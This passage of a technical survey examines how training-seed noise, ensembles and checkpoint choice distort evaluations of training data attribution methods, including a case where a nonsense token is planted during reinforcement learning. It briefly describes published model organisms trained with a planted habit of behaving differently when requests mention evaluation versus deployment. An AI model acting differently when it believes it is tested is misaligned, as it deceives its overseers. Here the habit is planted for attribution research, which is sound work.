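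One study tested eight methods on four tabular datasets, CIFAR-10 and a text classification task, leaving out 50 or 100 training examples one at a time and using 100 seeds. Grad-Dot was among the methods that agreed best with the reference after a little further training, but its agreement declined as training continued. Agreement for influence functions computed with CG or LiSSA declined less but didn't reach Grad-Dot's peak. TRAK with a single model did poorly. All methods agreed much less with the reference on the image and text data, so Grad-Dot's early lead there doesn't make it reliable.

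In tests based on retraining from scratch, influence functions and TRAK usually do better than Grad-Dot. The ranking of methods can therefore change with the target quantity, even if nobody chooses a favourable checkpoint.

Averaging the reference over more seeds improved its agreement with the attribution methods, and 10 or 20 seeds gave most of the gain. Wei and colleagues measured this by taking each method's highest agreement at any point in the further training. Picking the highest value can inflate the measured agreement, but averaging makes the reference less noisy and should reduce that inflation, so the improvement is probably real.

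### Which variation is error

Whether a difference between runs counts as error depends on the target quantity:

| Target quantity | Real differences | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect over training runs | Differences between datasets or training procedures | Differences between the scores from individual runs |
| Distribution of outputs over runs | The above, plus changes in how much outputs vary between runs | Errors from using too few runs |
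| Course of one run | Effects of that run's initialisation and data order | Steps between checkpoints that the method skips |
| Sensitivity of one final model | Differences between that model and models from other seeds | Seeds of the further training |

Random projections and other sampling within a method add error in all four rows.

This changes how to read the experiment with the two swapped images. If the goal is to estimate the average effect over runs, the 60% drop in the image's score is an error, and f-INE's steadier score is an advantage. But the image may really have lowered the loss more when the network saw it early. In that case, a method that gave it the same score in both runs would be wrong about at least one of them, which matters to someone who wants to explain each run separately. Panda and colleagues also note that some applications require the value of data in one specific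 run.

A numerical example shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose an example's true effect varies between models with a standard deviation of 2, and a method's own sampling adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The typical errors are:

| Score used | Error for the average effect over runs | Error for the effect on one given model |
|---|---|---|
| From the given model alone | 2.2 | 1.0 |
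| Average over ten other models | 0.7 | 2.1 |

Averaging attribution scores over several runs reduces the error by two thirds when the target is the average over runs, but doubles it when the target is the single model under study. The averaged scores get a higher linear datamodeling score (LDS) because the LDS tests predictions about newly trained models. A higher LDS after averaging is therefore not evidence that the scores explain the model under study better. Nor is a higher LDS from choosing a different checkpoint, since that checkpoint's scores may simply be closest to the average over runs.

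Researchers can use two tests to separate an attribution method's sampling error from the variation between models. The first repeats the attribution on the same checkpoint with new random projections, which shows the sampling error. The second repeats it on models trained with other seeds, which adds the variation between models. If the scores differ much more in the second test, most of the variation comes from the models, and someone who wants to explain one model should not average the scores across models.

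## Retraining noise in the linear datamodeling score

Retraining noise, the variation between models trained on the same subset with different seeds, lowers the LDS of every method. Vary and colleagues worked out how large this effect is and how to correct for it. They tested their corrections on three collections of retrained models, which they call retraining banks and have published:

| Model and dataset | Subsets | Seeds per subset | Retrained models | Queries |
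|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | 300 | 40 | 12,000 | 2,000 |
| BERT on QNLI | 400 | 20 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| GPT-2 on WikiText-2 | 400 | 20 | 8,000 | 481 |

BERT is a language model, and QNLI is the task of judging whether a sentence answers a question. Each subset contains half of the training data.

### How noise lowers the correlation

Take a single query, such as a photograph of a dog, and let f(S, ξ) be the output of a model trained on subset S with seed ξ. This output is the sum of two parts:

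f(S, ξ) = F(S) + ε(S, ξ)

F(S) is the mean output over all seeds, and ε is the retraining noise, which averages to zero for every subset. The LDS should measure how well a method's predictions correlate with F, but a researcher who trains R models per subset observes only F plus the average of R noise terms.

The noise is unrelated to the predictions, so it doesn't change their covariance with the outputs. It does raise the variance of the averaged outputs, from σ_F² to σ_F² + σ_ε²/R. A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so the researcher can expect

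observed correlation = ρ / √(1 + λ/R), with λ = σ_ε²/σ_F²

where ρ is the correlation without retraining noise and λ is the noise-to-signal ratio. Charles Spearman, who gave the rank correlation its name, described this attenuation in 1904. The derivation uses the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, but the rank correlation behaves almost the same way if the data are roughly normal.

The median query on CIFAR-10 has a λ of 3.43. The noise then has a standard deviation 1.85 times that of F, so two models trained on the same half of the data usually differ more than the average models for two different halves. The median is only 0.19 on QNLI and 0.39 on WikiText-2. For a method with a noise-free correlation of 0.50, the formula gives:

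| Seeds per subset | CIFAR-10 | QNLI | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Retraining noise lowers the correlation, and adding more subsets only makes the estimate of that lowered correlation more precise. With one seed per subset on CIFAR-10, even a perfect method would reach a correlation of only 0.48.

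Much of the difference between the datasets probably arises because the CIFAR-10 models start training from random parameters, while BERT and GPT-2 start from pretrained checkpoints. For GPT-2, the seed determines only the data order and the dropout.

### Smaller gaps and scores that don't compare

For any one query, retraining noise multiplies every method's expected correlation by the same factor, which preserves the order of the methods but shrinks the gaps between them. If two methods have noise-free correlations of 0.50 and 0.40 on the median CIFAR-10 query, the gap falls from 0.10 to 0.05 with one seed per subset. The error from the limited number of subsets doesn't shrink with the gap, so the better method is harder to identify.

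The order can change once researchers average over queries, because λ differs between them. Suppose a test has one noisy query with λ = 3 and one query without noise:

| Method and test | Noisy query | Noise-free query | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, without retraining noise | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| B, without retraining noise | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| A, one seed per subset | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
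| B, one seed per subset | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Method A is better on average, but method B scores higher because A does well on the query where retraining noise obscures good performance. Nobody has shown how often this happens in real benchmarks. It can happen only when the methods do well on different queries and those queries differ a lot in λ.

Comparing scores across papers is riskier because the number of seeds varies. Park and colleagues trained five models per subset and noted that noise lowers scores based on a single model per subset. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), which introduced the SOURCE method, used 20 seeds on CIFAR-10, 10 on MNIST, 5 on language tasks and 100 on small regression problems. It used as many seeds as was feasible because the LDS of several methods rose with the number of seeds. In the *dattri* benchmark, Deng and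 colleagues trained one model for each of 50 subsets.

With the λ of the median CIFAR-10 query, a method with a noise-free correlation of 0.50 would score 0.39 with five seeds and 0.46 with 20. A researcher who copies a baseline's score from a paper that used five seeds and tests her own method with 20 therefore gives her method an advantage of about 0.08.

Subset size also affects λ. If the effects of training examples add up, the variance of F is proportional to α(1 − α), where α is the share of the data that each subset keeps. Leaving out 1% of the data instead of half makes this variance about 25 times smaller. If the noise stays the same, λ on CIFAR-10 rises from 3.43 to about 87. Leaving out one of 50,000 images raises it to about 43,000, and a noise-free correlation of 0.50 would fall below 0.01 even with five seeds. This rough estimate fits the results for SOURCE and its competitors,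 which all had a much lower LDS when the subsets left out a single example.

### Attribution noise differs between methods

Attribution noise lowers the LDS too. For an attribution ensemble with E members, the same argument as for retraining noise gives approximately

correlation = ρ / √(1 + c/E)

Here ρ is the correlation without attribution noise, and c is the ratio of attribution noise to signal in the method's predictions. Unlike λ, c depends on the method, so attribution noise lowers some methods' scores more than others.

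Two invented methods, X and Y, both have a correlation of 0.50 without attribution noise, but c is 4 for X and 0.5 for Y. Leaving out retraining noise, their expected correlations are:

| Models averaged | X (c = 4) | Y (c = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.49 |

Y is better than X when both use one model and when both use ten. But X would appear slightly better in a table that compared X averaged over ten models with Y computed from one.

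On CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues report an LDS of 0.271 for TRAK with 20 models and 0.037 for influence functions with one. The number of models alone would not explain this gap. Averaging over 20 models raises a correlation by a factor of at most √20, or about 4.5, and approaches that limit only if the single-model scores are almost pure noise. Even then, influence functions would reach only about 0.17. On QNLI, TRAK scored 0.416 with ten models and influence functions scored 0.114 with one. The same calculation gives influence functions a limit of 0.36, also below TRAK's score, but their margin of error is so wide that TRAK's lead is less certain.

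Deng and colleagues report separate results for TRAK with 1, 10 and 50 models in the *dattri* benchmark. For logistic regression on MNIST, TRAK with one model did worse than influence functions, and TRAK with 10 or 50 models did about as well as them. For a small neural network on the same data, TRAK with 50 models had the highest LDS. The influence functions used one model, so this result alone doesn't show that TRAK is the better method.

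Computing time is also a fair basis for comparison. On the small network, attribution took 68 seconds for TRAK with 50 models and 611 seconds for influence functions computed with CG. TRAK is faster if its 50 models are already trained, but otherwise the comparison should also include the time to train them.

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* reports separate results for one model and for ten. Averaging over models helped TRAK, influence functions and SOURCE most. In tests on models that had not converged or had been trained on two datasets in turn, SOURCE with one model usually beat the other methods with ten. This lead is more convincing because the other methods had the advantage of more models.

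Some ensembles don't need a separate training run for each member. In *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) computed attributions several times from the same trained model, each time with a different dropout mask, which switches off a random part of the network. For three image classifiers, TRAK with five trained models and many dropout masks reached a higher LDS than ordinary TRAK with 25 trained models. The formula with c/E doesn't cover such ensembles, because members from the same trained model share part of their noise. Researchers who use them need to report the number of both trained models and masks.

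### Correcting for retraining noise

Spearman also proposed a correction for attenuation, and Vary and colleagues adapted it to retrained models. It needs at least two seeds per subset and works on one query at a time:

1. For each subset, compute the variance of the outputs over seeds, dividing by R − 1. Two outputs of 2 and 4, for example, have a variance of 2.
2. Average these variances over all subsets to estimate the noise variance σ_ε².
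3. Compute the variance of the seed-averaged outputs across subsets and subtract σ_ε²/R. The result estimates σ_F², the variance without noise.
4. Divide the covariance between predictions and averaged outputs by the standard deviation of the predictions and by the estimated σ_F.

Suppose σ_F² is 1, σ_ε² is 3.43, the covariance is 0.5 and the predictions have a standard deviation of 1. With two seeds, the averaged outputs have a variance of 1 + 3.43/2 = 2.715, so the uncorrected correlation is 0.5/√2.715, or 0.30. Step 3 subtracts 1.715 from the variance, which raises the correlation to 0.50.

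Two seeds give a very poor estimate of the noise for any one subset, but step 2 averages over hundreds of subsets, so the errors largely cancel. The correction needs repeated outputs to estimate λ, so it can't be applied to a benchmark with one model per subset.

The correction also removes a tradeoff in how to divide a fixed number of retrained models. Without it, a researcher has to choose between more seeds, which reduce the attenuation, and more subsets, which reduce the sampling error. Vary and colleagues prove that with the best balance between the two, a bound on the error falls with the cube root of the number of models. With the correction and a fixed number of seeds, the bound falls with the square root. Making the bound ten times smaller therefore takes 1,000 times as many models without the correction and 100 times as many with it.

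In the CIFAR-10 test, correction with two seeds removed much of the bias that remained after plain averaging over 20 seeds. The reference scores came from separate seeds, so shared noise doesn't explain why the corrected estimates agreed with them.

Researchers who want the usual five-seed score, for example to compare a new method with published results, can estimate the noise-free correlation and λ from two seeds, then divide the correlation by √(1 + λ/5) to restore the attenuation expected with five seeds. In tests on the three banks, this matched the accuracy of training five models per subset while retraining 2.1 to 5.2 times fewer models. Using two seeds instead of five on the same subsets would alone cut the number of models by a factor of 2.5, so most of the reduction comes from needing fewer seeds.

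### Forecasting a larger ensemble

The ensemble formula lets researchers compare methods at the same ensemble size without computing every large ensemble. They first estimate c from a few members. Subtracting the predictions of one member from those of another cancels the signal they share, so half the variance of the difference is the attribution noise. The forecast for E members, based on the corrected correlation of K members, is

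forecast for E = correlation for K × √((1 + c/K) / (1 + c/E))

With two members, Method X would have a correlation of 0.29. For c = 4, the formula multiplies this by 1.46 and correctly predicts 0.42 for ten members.

Forecasts from two members came within 0.008 of the measured LDS on CIFAR-10 and QNLI, and within 0.005 on WikiText-2. TRAK on CIFAR-10 with one model per member was an exception. Its scores were so noisy that Vary and colleagues needed five members to estimate c reliably.

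The forecast describes an average ensemble. If the first two members happen to be unusually good, the forecast will be too high, and testing them on more subsets won't correct that.

### The bias from too few subsets

Even without any noise, the rank correlation from a small number of subsets is too low on average. With M subsets, its expected value is

((M − 2) · ρ + 3τ) / (M + 1)

where ρ is the rank correlation over all possible subsets. Kendall's τ is another measure of agreement between two rankings. It is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders.

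τ appears because a rank counts comparisons with other subsets. The rank correlation multiplies the predicted rank of each subset by its actual rank, and so combines comparisons from both rankings. When both comparisons involve the same other subset, they measure τ instead of ρ. This happens more often when there are few subsets, and τ is usually the smaller of the two.

For normally distributed data with a Pearson correlation of 0.50, ρ is 0.48 and τ is 0.33. The expected rank correlation is 0.39 with 4 subsets, 0.47 with 32 and 0.48 with 100. Most benchmarks use 50 or more subsets, which keeps the bias in this example below 0.01. This bias matters much less than retraining noise on CIFAR-10, unless researchers want to use far fewer subsets.

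They can remove the bias with a formula that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1948:

unbiased estimate = ((M + 1) · ρ̂ − 3τ̂) / (M − 2)

The hats mark values computed from the M subsets. In the earlier example of four documents, the first two of four subsets swapped places, which gave a rank correlation of 0.8. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs, so τ̂ is 5/6 − 1/6 = 0.67, and the unbiased estimate is (5 × 0.8 − 2)/2 = 1, which is implausible for rankings that disagree. The formula is right on average but can be far off for a single query, so it works best when researchers average over many queries.

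Vary and colleagues tested the estimator with TRAK and 2,000 queries on CIFAR-10, drawing small samples from the 300 subsets. With only 4 subsets, the typical error was 3.2% of the LDS computed from all 300. With 32 subsets, the estimate was as accurate as the ordinary rank correlation with 96 subsets.

The four subsets in these results required 160 retrained models because each output was an average over all 40 seeds. This averaging had already removed most of the retraining noise, so the results don't show that four retrained models are enough. Vary and colleagues found similar gains for other methods with five seeds, but the reference scores in that test used the same five seeds. The test therefore shows that the formula removes the error from having few subsets, but it doesn't show that the formula removes retraining noise.

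### Where the assumptions strain

The noise correction assumes that the retraining seeds are independent of each other and of the attributed models. Researchers can usually arrange this by using separate models for attribution and testing, as the *dattri* benchmark does.

The WikiText-2 bank doesn't fully meet the assumption, because it reuses the same seeds for every subset. A seed that raises the output by 0.3 on every subset doesn't change their ranking, but the correction would count that increase as noise. Vary and colleagues therefore first subtract each seed's average over all subsets. The subsets may still share some noise, so Vary and colleagues' error bounds don't strictly apply to this bank.

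The second assumption is that the predictions and outputs are jointly normal. The noise correction doesn't depend on this assumption, but the correction gives a Pearson correlation r, and the LDS is a rank correlation. Vary and colleagues convert r to a rank correlation with the formula (6/π) · arcsin(r/2), which holds for normal data and turns 0.50 into 0.48.

In 220 combinations of dataset, method, seeds and ensemble size, the LDS differed from the value expected for normal data by less than 0.006, so the conversion rarely matters in practice. The data still aren't exactly normal. On CIFAR-10, extreme outputs are more common than in a normal distribution, but averaging over seeds makes the outputs more normal, which suggests that the noise causes the extremes. On WikiText-2, averaging makes the outputs less normal, so the non-normality probably comes from F itself, and more seeds won't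 remove it.

The correction can also fail on very noisy queries, where subtracting the noise may leave a variance close to zero and produce an absurdly high correlation. To prevent this in their experiments, Vary and colleagues never let the corrected variance fall below a quarter of the uncorrected one, so the correction removes only part of the attenuation for queries with λ/R above 3. With two seeds, this affects queries with λ above 6. CIFAR-10 may have quite a few of these, since its median λ is 3.43.

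Correcting for retraining noise also assumes that the target is the average effect over training runs. The correction estimates the variation between seeds only to subtract it, so a method gets no credit for predicting changes in that variation, even though Mlodozeniec and colleagues count such changes as influence.

There may be no retraining noise to correct when the goal is to measure the effect of data on one particular model. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) fix the initial parameters, the data order and every other random choice, and ask how the same run would have ended with different data. Their method tracks the effect of each example's weight exactly through every training step. It requires a training procedure in which small changes to the data have smooth effects, so ordinary procedures often need adjusting.

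For CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with 1% of the data removed, MAGIC's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the actual outputs, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. With fresh seeds and one model per subset, even a perfect method would score only about 0.11, given the rough λ of 87 for subsets of this size. The score of 0.96 is therefore possible only because the seeds are fixed, and it isn't comparable with an ordinary LDS.

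The difference in target quantity may also help explain two very different scores for EK-FAC. On GPT-2 and WikiText data, *Bergson* reports an LDS of 0.257 for EK-FAC, 0.387 for SOURCE and 0.983 for MAGIC, in a test modelled on that of Ilyas and Engstrom. Vary and colleagues report 0.464 for EK-FAC, but they averaged its scores over ten models and used five seeds per subset. The batch sizes also differed, at 64 and 8. These scores therefore don't show that one implementation of EK-FAC is better than the other.

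### Noise correction doesn't undo the choice of a checkpoint

If a researcher has picked the checkpoint with the highest LDS, correcting for retraining noise increases the selection inflation, because the correction multiplies the whole score. Suppose a method averages 0.30 over its checkpoints in a two-seed test on CIFAR-10, and its best checkpoint scores 0.33 by luck. With a λ of 3.43, the correction raises these scores to 0.49 and 0.54, so the inflation grows from 0.03 to 0.05.

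The unbiased estimator for small numbers of subsets doesn't remove this bias either. It is unbiased for a checkpoint fixed in advance, but the highest of ten such estimates is still too high on average.

Attribution noise is also easy to confuse with variation in the LDS. Noisy attribution scores lower a method's LDS in every run, but the LDS may change little from run to run because it averages over hundreds of queries. Deng and colleagues repeated two *dattri* tests with five seeds for the attributed model, and then with five different sets of subsets. The error bars were small, except for methods that scored close to zero. These error bars don't measure how much attribution noise lowers the LDS, because it lowers all five results alike.

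Selection inflation depends on how much the LDS varies, and the error bars suggest that this inflation may be modest in those two tests. But the bars show the standard error of a mean over five repetitions. The inflation depends on the standard deviation of a single result, which is √5, or about 2.2, times as large. Deng and colleagues also tried only one epoch per run, so their test doesn't show how much the LDS differs between checkpoints.

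The scores in the *dattri* benchmark are the best results of a search over settings. Deng and colleagues tried six regularisation strengths for influence functions computed with CG, and two projection sizes for TRAK. More seeds or subsets would make each score more accurate, but influence functions would still have the advantage of being tried with six settings instead of two.

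## A planted behaviour in reinforcement learning

BehaviorTrace tests whether attribution can find the training responses from which a language model learned a behaviour during reinforcement learning. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) ran this evaluation on three training seeds and reached a different conclusion about the same attribution method each time. By contrast, the LDS barely changed when Deng and colleagues repeated two *dattri* tests with new seeds.

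In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own output. It writes responses to a prompt, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Snapshot of Influence* that this breaks the usual assumption of a fixed training set. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe in *RL-IF* how a single response changes the model's parameters and, through them, the later responses it learns from. On a simulated walking robot, TracIn had an LDS of 0.055 ± 0.102, indistinguishable from zero. Their method, which follows a response's effect through later training, reached 0.192 ± 0.033.

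### Planting the cause

Nautiyal made the attribution task easier by planting a known cause. He first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, for 200 steps on ten examples that link the nonsense word "frobnitz" to the nonsense token "QZXBT". The model then went through 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, with four prompts per step and four responses per prompt. During the first 200 of these steps, a random half of the responses were eligible for an 8-point bonus, which they received if they contained QZXBT. The task is to find the responses that received the bonus.

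The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each response with the rest of a group of responses to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward from the response's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that response. If two of four otherwise equal responses get the bonus, the rewards 8, 8, 0 and 0 become advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is 0 and the group has no effect on the model.

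Nautiyal tested whether the bonus responses cause the habit by retraining without them in an earlier, similar setup. The share of 20 test prompts that the model answered with QZXBT fell by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 on three seeds. Removing the same number of other responses did not change the share.

The final share was 1.00, 0.40 and 0.70 in the main runs, which differed only in seed. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reports similar variation across 20 GRPO runs on arithmetic puzzles with a model of the same size. The share of puzzles solved stayed between 0.34 and 0.49, but the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 0.26 to 0.90. The paper concludes that behaviours vary most when training constrains them only weakly. That may apply to QZXBT, which earned no bonus in the last 800 steps.

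### Gradient size does as well as the attribution methods

Nautiyal first scored whole training steps. Each step has one gradient, so all its responses share a score. The targeted methods compare this gradient with the gradient of producing QZXBT. One of them, GAS, comes from *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022). As in the diffusion tests, it normalises the gradients, so only their directions affect the score.

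Hammoudeh and Lowd designed GAS because large gradients can dominate influence scores. They hid 150 handwritten zeros, labelled as aeroplanes, among 10,000 photographs. The network learned the zeros so well that their gradients became tiny, and the usual methods did not reliably rank them as influential for a new zero. Using only the gradients' directions greatly improved the rankings.

BehaviorTrace therefore includes a control that ranks steps by gradient length alone. This control uses no target, so it uses no information about QZXBT. Each method selects as many responses as received the bonus, and the table gives the share of the selected responses that received it.

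| Method | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAS (the plain dot product scores the same) | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| TRAK-style | 0.399 | 0.384 | 0.415 |
| TracIn, from checkpoints | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
| Gradient size only | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Random choice from all steps | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |
| Random choice from the early steps that trained the model | 0.472 | 0.468 | 0.432 |

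The targeted methods score 4.1 to 4.9 times chance, but the control (fourth row) scores 4.2 to 4.5 times chance. On seeds 0 and 1, no targeted method scores higher than the control.

Gradient size works because GRPO computes advantages from reward differences within each group. A step has a large gradient when many of its groups have unequal rewards, and the bonus makes rewards unequal. Methods that use gradient direction also have the problem, probably because a step without a gradient scores zero under either kind of method.

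The last row is the more damaging comparison, because picking responses at random from the steps when the bonus was on offer, using no other information, beats every method on every seed. Among those early steps, all the methods scored within 0.03 of chance. They had little room to do better. Each step mixes responses with and without the bonus, so even a perfect ranking of steps would reach only 0.55 to 0.58.

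### Three seeds, three verdicts

Telling responses apart within a step requires a separate gradient for each. The training logs contain no response texts, so Nautiyal generated new groups of responses from the step 100 checkpoint of each run. The score is the AUC (0.5 is chance) for ranking responses with QZXBT above those without it in the same group. The model was not trained on any of these responses, so the test shows whether the behaviour can be detected from a response's gradient, which is easier than finding what caused it.

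By step 100, the models used QZXBT in 82% to 93% of responses. Responses without it were unusual, so their words had a low average probability under the model. This average, a measure of fluency, predicted whether a response contained QZXBT at least as well as any gradient method did. On seed 2, it scored 0.724, compared with 0.721 for gradient size and 0.669 for GAS.

Nautiyal therefore removed the part of each score that fluency could predict. The target also changed, to the difference between the gradients of two sentences that are identical except that one contains QZXBT and the other a neutral word. The results, with 95% intervals, were:

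| Seed | Directional method (GAS) | Gradient size only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.486 (0.415 to 0.570) | 0.726 (0.655 to 0.787) |
| 1 | 0.624 (0.548 to 0.700) | 0.524 (0.428 to 0.615) |
| 2 | 0.629 (0.573 to 0.688) | 0.737 (0.684 to 0.789) |

A researcher who ran only seed 0 would conclude that direction carries no information. One who ran only seed 1 would conclude that direction works and gradient size does not. On seed 2 both work, and size works better. Nautiyal had decided in advance to count the directional method as successful only if it clearly beat both chance and gradient size, with an interval no wider than 0.15. No seed met all the conditions, though seed 1 came close, with an interval 0.152 wide.

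### What each reporting convention would give

Nautiyal then generated a second set of responses from two of the same checkpoints. On seed 0, the directional method scored 0.446 and gradient size 0.667, much as before. On seed 1, the order of the two methods reversed, although the model was the same. The directional method fell from 0.624 to 0.526, with an interval that now included 0.5, and gradient size rose from 0.524 to 0.581.

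The five draws support very different headlines:

| What the researcher reports | Directional method | Gradient size only |
|---|---|---|
| First draw from seed 0 | 0.486 | 0.726 |
| First draw from seed 1 | 0.624 | 0.524 |
| Mean of all five draws | 0.542 | 0.647 |
| Best of the five draws | 0.629 | 0.737 |
| Best for direction, mean for size | 0.629 | 0.647 |

The directional method's best score, 0.629, is 0.087 above its mean of about 0.54. With five independent scores and the same standard deviation (0.08), the best would be about 0.095 above the mean by chance, so 0.629 is what one would expect from the best of five draws. Reporting the best draw for the directional method alone nearly closes its gap to the control, gradient size, which scored higher in four of the five draws.

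The mean of 0.542 counts seeds 0 and 1 twice. Averaging within each seed first gives 0.557, with a 95% interval of 0.35 to 0.76 based on the three seed averages. The data are therefore compatible with the method being anywhere from useless to fairly good.

### Why the interval from one run is too narrow

The intervals in the table of seeds come from a bootstrap that resamples the groups of responses many times and recomputes the AUC each time. Like the published error bars for the LDS, these intervals leave out variation between training runs, because every repetition uses the same trained model.

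Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, gives a formula for separating such sources of variation, in a study of agents in a small grid world. In simplified form, the variance of a mean over S training runs with D draws each is

σ_run²/S + σ_draw²/(S · D)

The bootstrap estimates only σ_draw. For the directional method, the intervals imply a σ_draw of about 0.04. The three seeds' first scores vary more than that, which implies a σ_run of about 0.07, though three runs allow only a rough estimate. With these values, the standard error of the mean would be:

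| Training runs | Draws per run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.081 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.071 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.047 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.025 |

Taking ten draws from one model barely reduces the error, but taking one draw from each of ten runs cuts it by more than two thirds. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) reports a similar imbalance for models that predict where a person is looking. In one comparison, the interval over training seeds was about six times as wide as the bootstrap interval over images.

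Nautiyal also argues that the bootstrap misses the variation between draws from the same model. That seems too strong, because resampling groups approximates a fresh draw. But a fresh draw has its own sampling error, so its estimate would fall outside the first draw's 95% interval about 17% of the time even if nothing else changed. Ordinary sampling could explain the drop from 0.624 to 0.526, which is about 1.8 standard errors of the difference if both draws were equally precise.

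The differences between seeds are harder to explain that way. Gradient size scored 0.726 and 0.667 on seed 0 but 0.524 and 0.581 on seed 1, so the trained models themselves probably differ. Nautiyal is more cautious and says that two draws per checkpoint are too few to separate the two sources of variation.

Turning the score into a verdict makes the instability look worse, because a small change can move the end of an interval across 0.5. In Reveron-Fonseca's experiments, evaluation noise made up 76% of the variance in a yes/no verdict on whether an agent had learned its task. Detecting a ten-point difference between two kinds of agent would take about a hundred seeds with the verdict, but only about ten with the success rate.

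A result can also be statistically significant in every run but differ in sign between runs. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) used GRPO to train a model to decide when to speak in a group conversation, and measured how far its decisions depended on its written reasoning. Three runs with the same reward gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, each significant on its own.

### The token-level result that held on every seed

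One of Nautiyal's results did repeat, in a test that used the gradient of the QZXBT tokens alone rather than of whole responses. The test measured this gradient's cosine with two targets. The in-context target comes from QZXBT where it occurs in the model's responses, and the constructed target comes from QZXBT placed at the start of a reply.

| Seed | In-context target | Constructed target |
|---|---|---|
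| 0 | 0.230 (0.211 to 0.248) | −0.027 (−0.040 to −0.012) |
| 1 | 0.114 (0.104 to 0.124) | 0.002 (−0.006 to 0.011) |
| 2 | 0.295 (0.257 to 0.334) | −0.111 (−0.139 to −0.083) |

The cosine with the in-context target was positive on all three seeds, and every interval lay above the 0.05 threshold that Nautiyal had set in advance. The size of the effect is much less certain, because the largest value is 2.6 times the smallest and none of the three intervals overlap. The interval from any one seed therefore excludes the values measured on the other two. A new run would probably give another positive value, but these data are not enough to predict whether it would be nearer 0.1 or 0.3.

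Even the sign rests on only three runs, and if signs were random, all three would come out this way one time in eight. Pure chance is unlikely, because the cosines are far larger than unrelated random vectors of this length would give (about 0.004). But the constructed target reached −0.111 on seed 2, so a target from the wrong context can produce a value about as large as seed 1's.

Nautiyal suggests that whole-response gradients lose this signal because QZXBT makes up only a few tokens of a long response, so scoring short passages might work better. The test doesn't show that yet. It compares gradients for the same token in similar contexts, where some alignment is unsurprising, and it doesn't rank any training responses.

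### How far the case reaches

BehaviorTrace is by one researcher and uses one small model, one algorithm and three seeds. The explanation for the size effect depends on GRPO's division by the standard deviation and may not apply to other algorithms. A text search would also find QZXBT without attribution, so the case provides little evidence about habits such as flattery that have no fixed wording.

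Nautiyal tested only GAS on single responses with the fluency controls, and only at step 100. Hammoudeh and Lowd add up GAS scores over many checkpoints of a run, so the instability may be specific to the single-checkpoint version. TRAK or TracIn might also be steadier.

The freshly generated responses are the most serious limitation, but better record-keeping can remove it. *TDA-RL organisms*, a published set of models with a different planted habit, includes every training response and the random state at each step, so researchers can replay a run exactly, delete chosen responses and measure the effect. The models' planted habit is to comply with requests that mention an evaluation and refuse those that mention deployment. The strength of the habit is the difference between the compliance rates for the two kinds of request.

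The habit's strength was about 0.98 at first. Deleting a tenth of the training signal, measured by the size of the advantages, lowered it to 0.59 when the deleted responses came from the groups that taught the habit and to 0.70 when they came from other groups. When only 1% or 4% was deleted, it made almost no difference which groups the responses came from. Even with the original responses saved, a deletion test may need to remove a large share of them to distinguish a good attribution method from a poor one.

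## Pretrained models: when different checkpoints ask different questions

When an attribution score changes between checkpoints, either the measurement is noisy or the example has a different effect at that point in training. Epoch sweeps on small models don't show which explanation is right. Researchers have a better chance of finding out with language models, because some developers have published checkpoints from throughout pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text, and a few have repeated pretraining with several seeds.

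### Scores that depend on the end point

In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) score examples without a query, by measuring how far a training step on each one moves the model towards its final parameters. Their models come from Pythia, a public family with 154 saved checkpoints per run, the last at step 143,000.

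Let θ_t be the parameters before a step, Δ the change that the step makes and θ* the final parameters. The contribution of the whole batch is the drop in squared distance to θ*:

contribution = ‖θ* − θ_t‖² − ‖θ* − θ_t − Δ‖² = 2Δ·(θ* − θ_t) − ‖Δ‖²

A step scores high if it points towards the final parameters and is not too long. Under plain gradient descent, Δ is the sum of one part Δ_k per example, so the batch's contribution divides into

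contribution of example k = 2Δ_k·(θ* − θ_t) − Δ_k·Δ

Late in training, the saved checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. Nishida and colleagues therefore compute Δ_k at the last checkpoint before the step, and replace Δ with the model's total movement from that checkpoint to the next. The formula then simplifies to 2Δ_k·(θ* − m), where m is the midpoint between the two checkpoints. An example scores high if its Δ_k points in the direction from m to θ*.

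The table shows how much the choice of θ* matters by comparing the original rankings, which use the final checkpoint, with rankings that use earlier ones. The comparison covers 1,000 examples in each of five intervals, which start at steps 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 115,000 and 130,000, and the results are averaged over the intervals.

| Reference step | Rank correlation | Shared top 5% | Shared bottom 5% | Intervals after the reference |
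|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | −0.554 | 6.4% | 14.8% | 4 of 5 |
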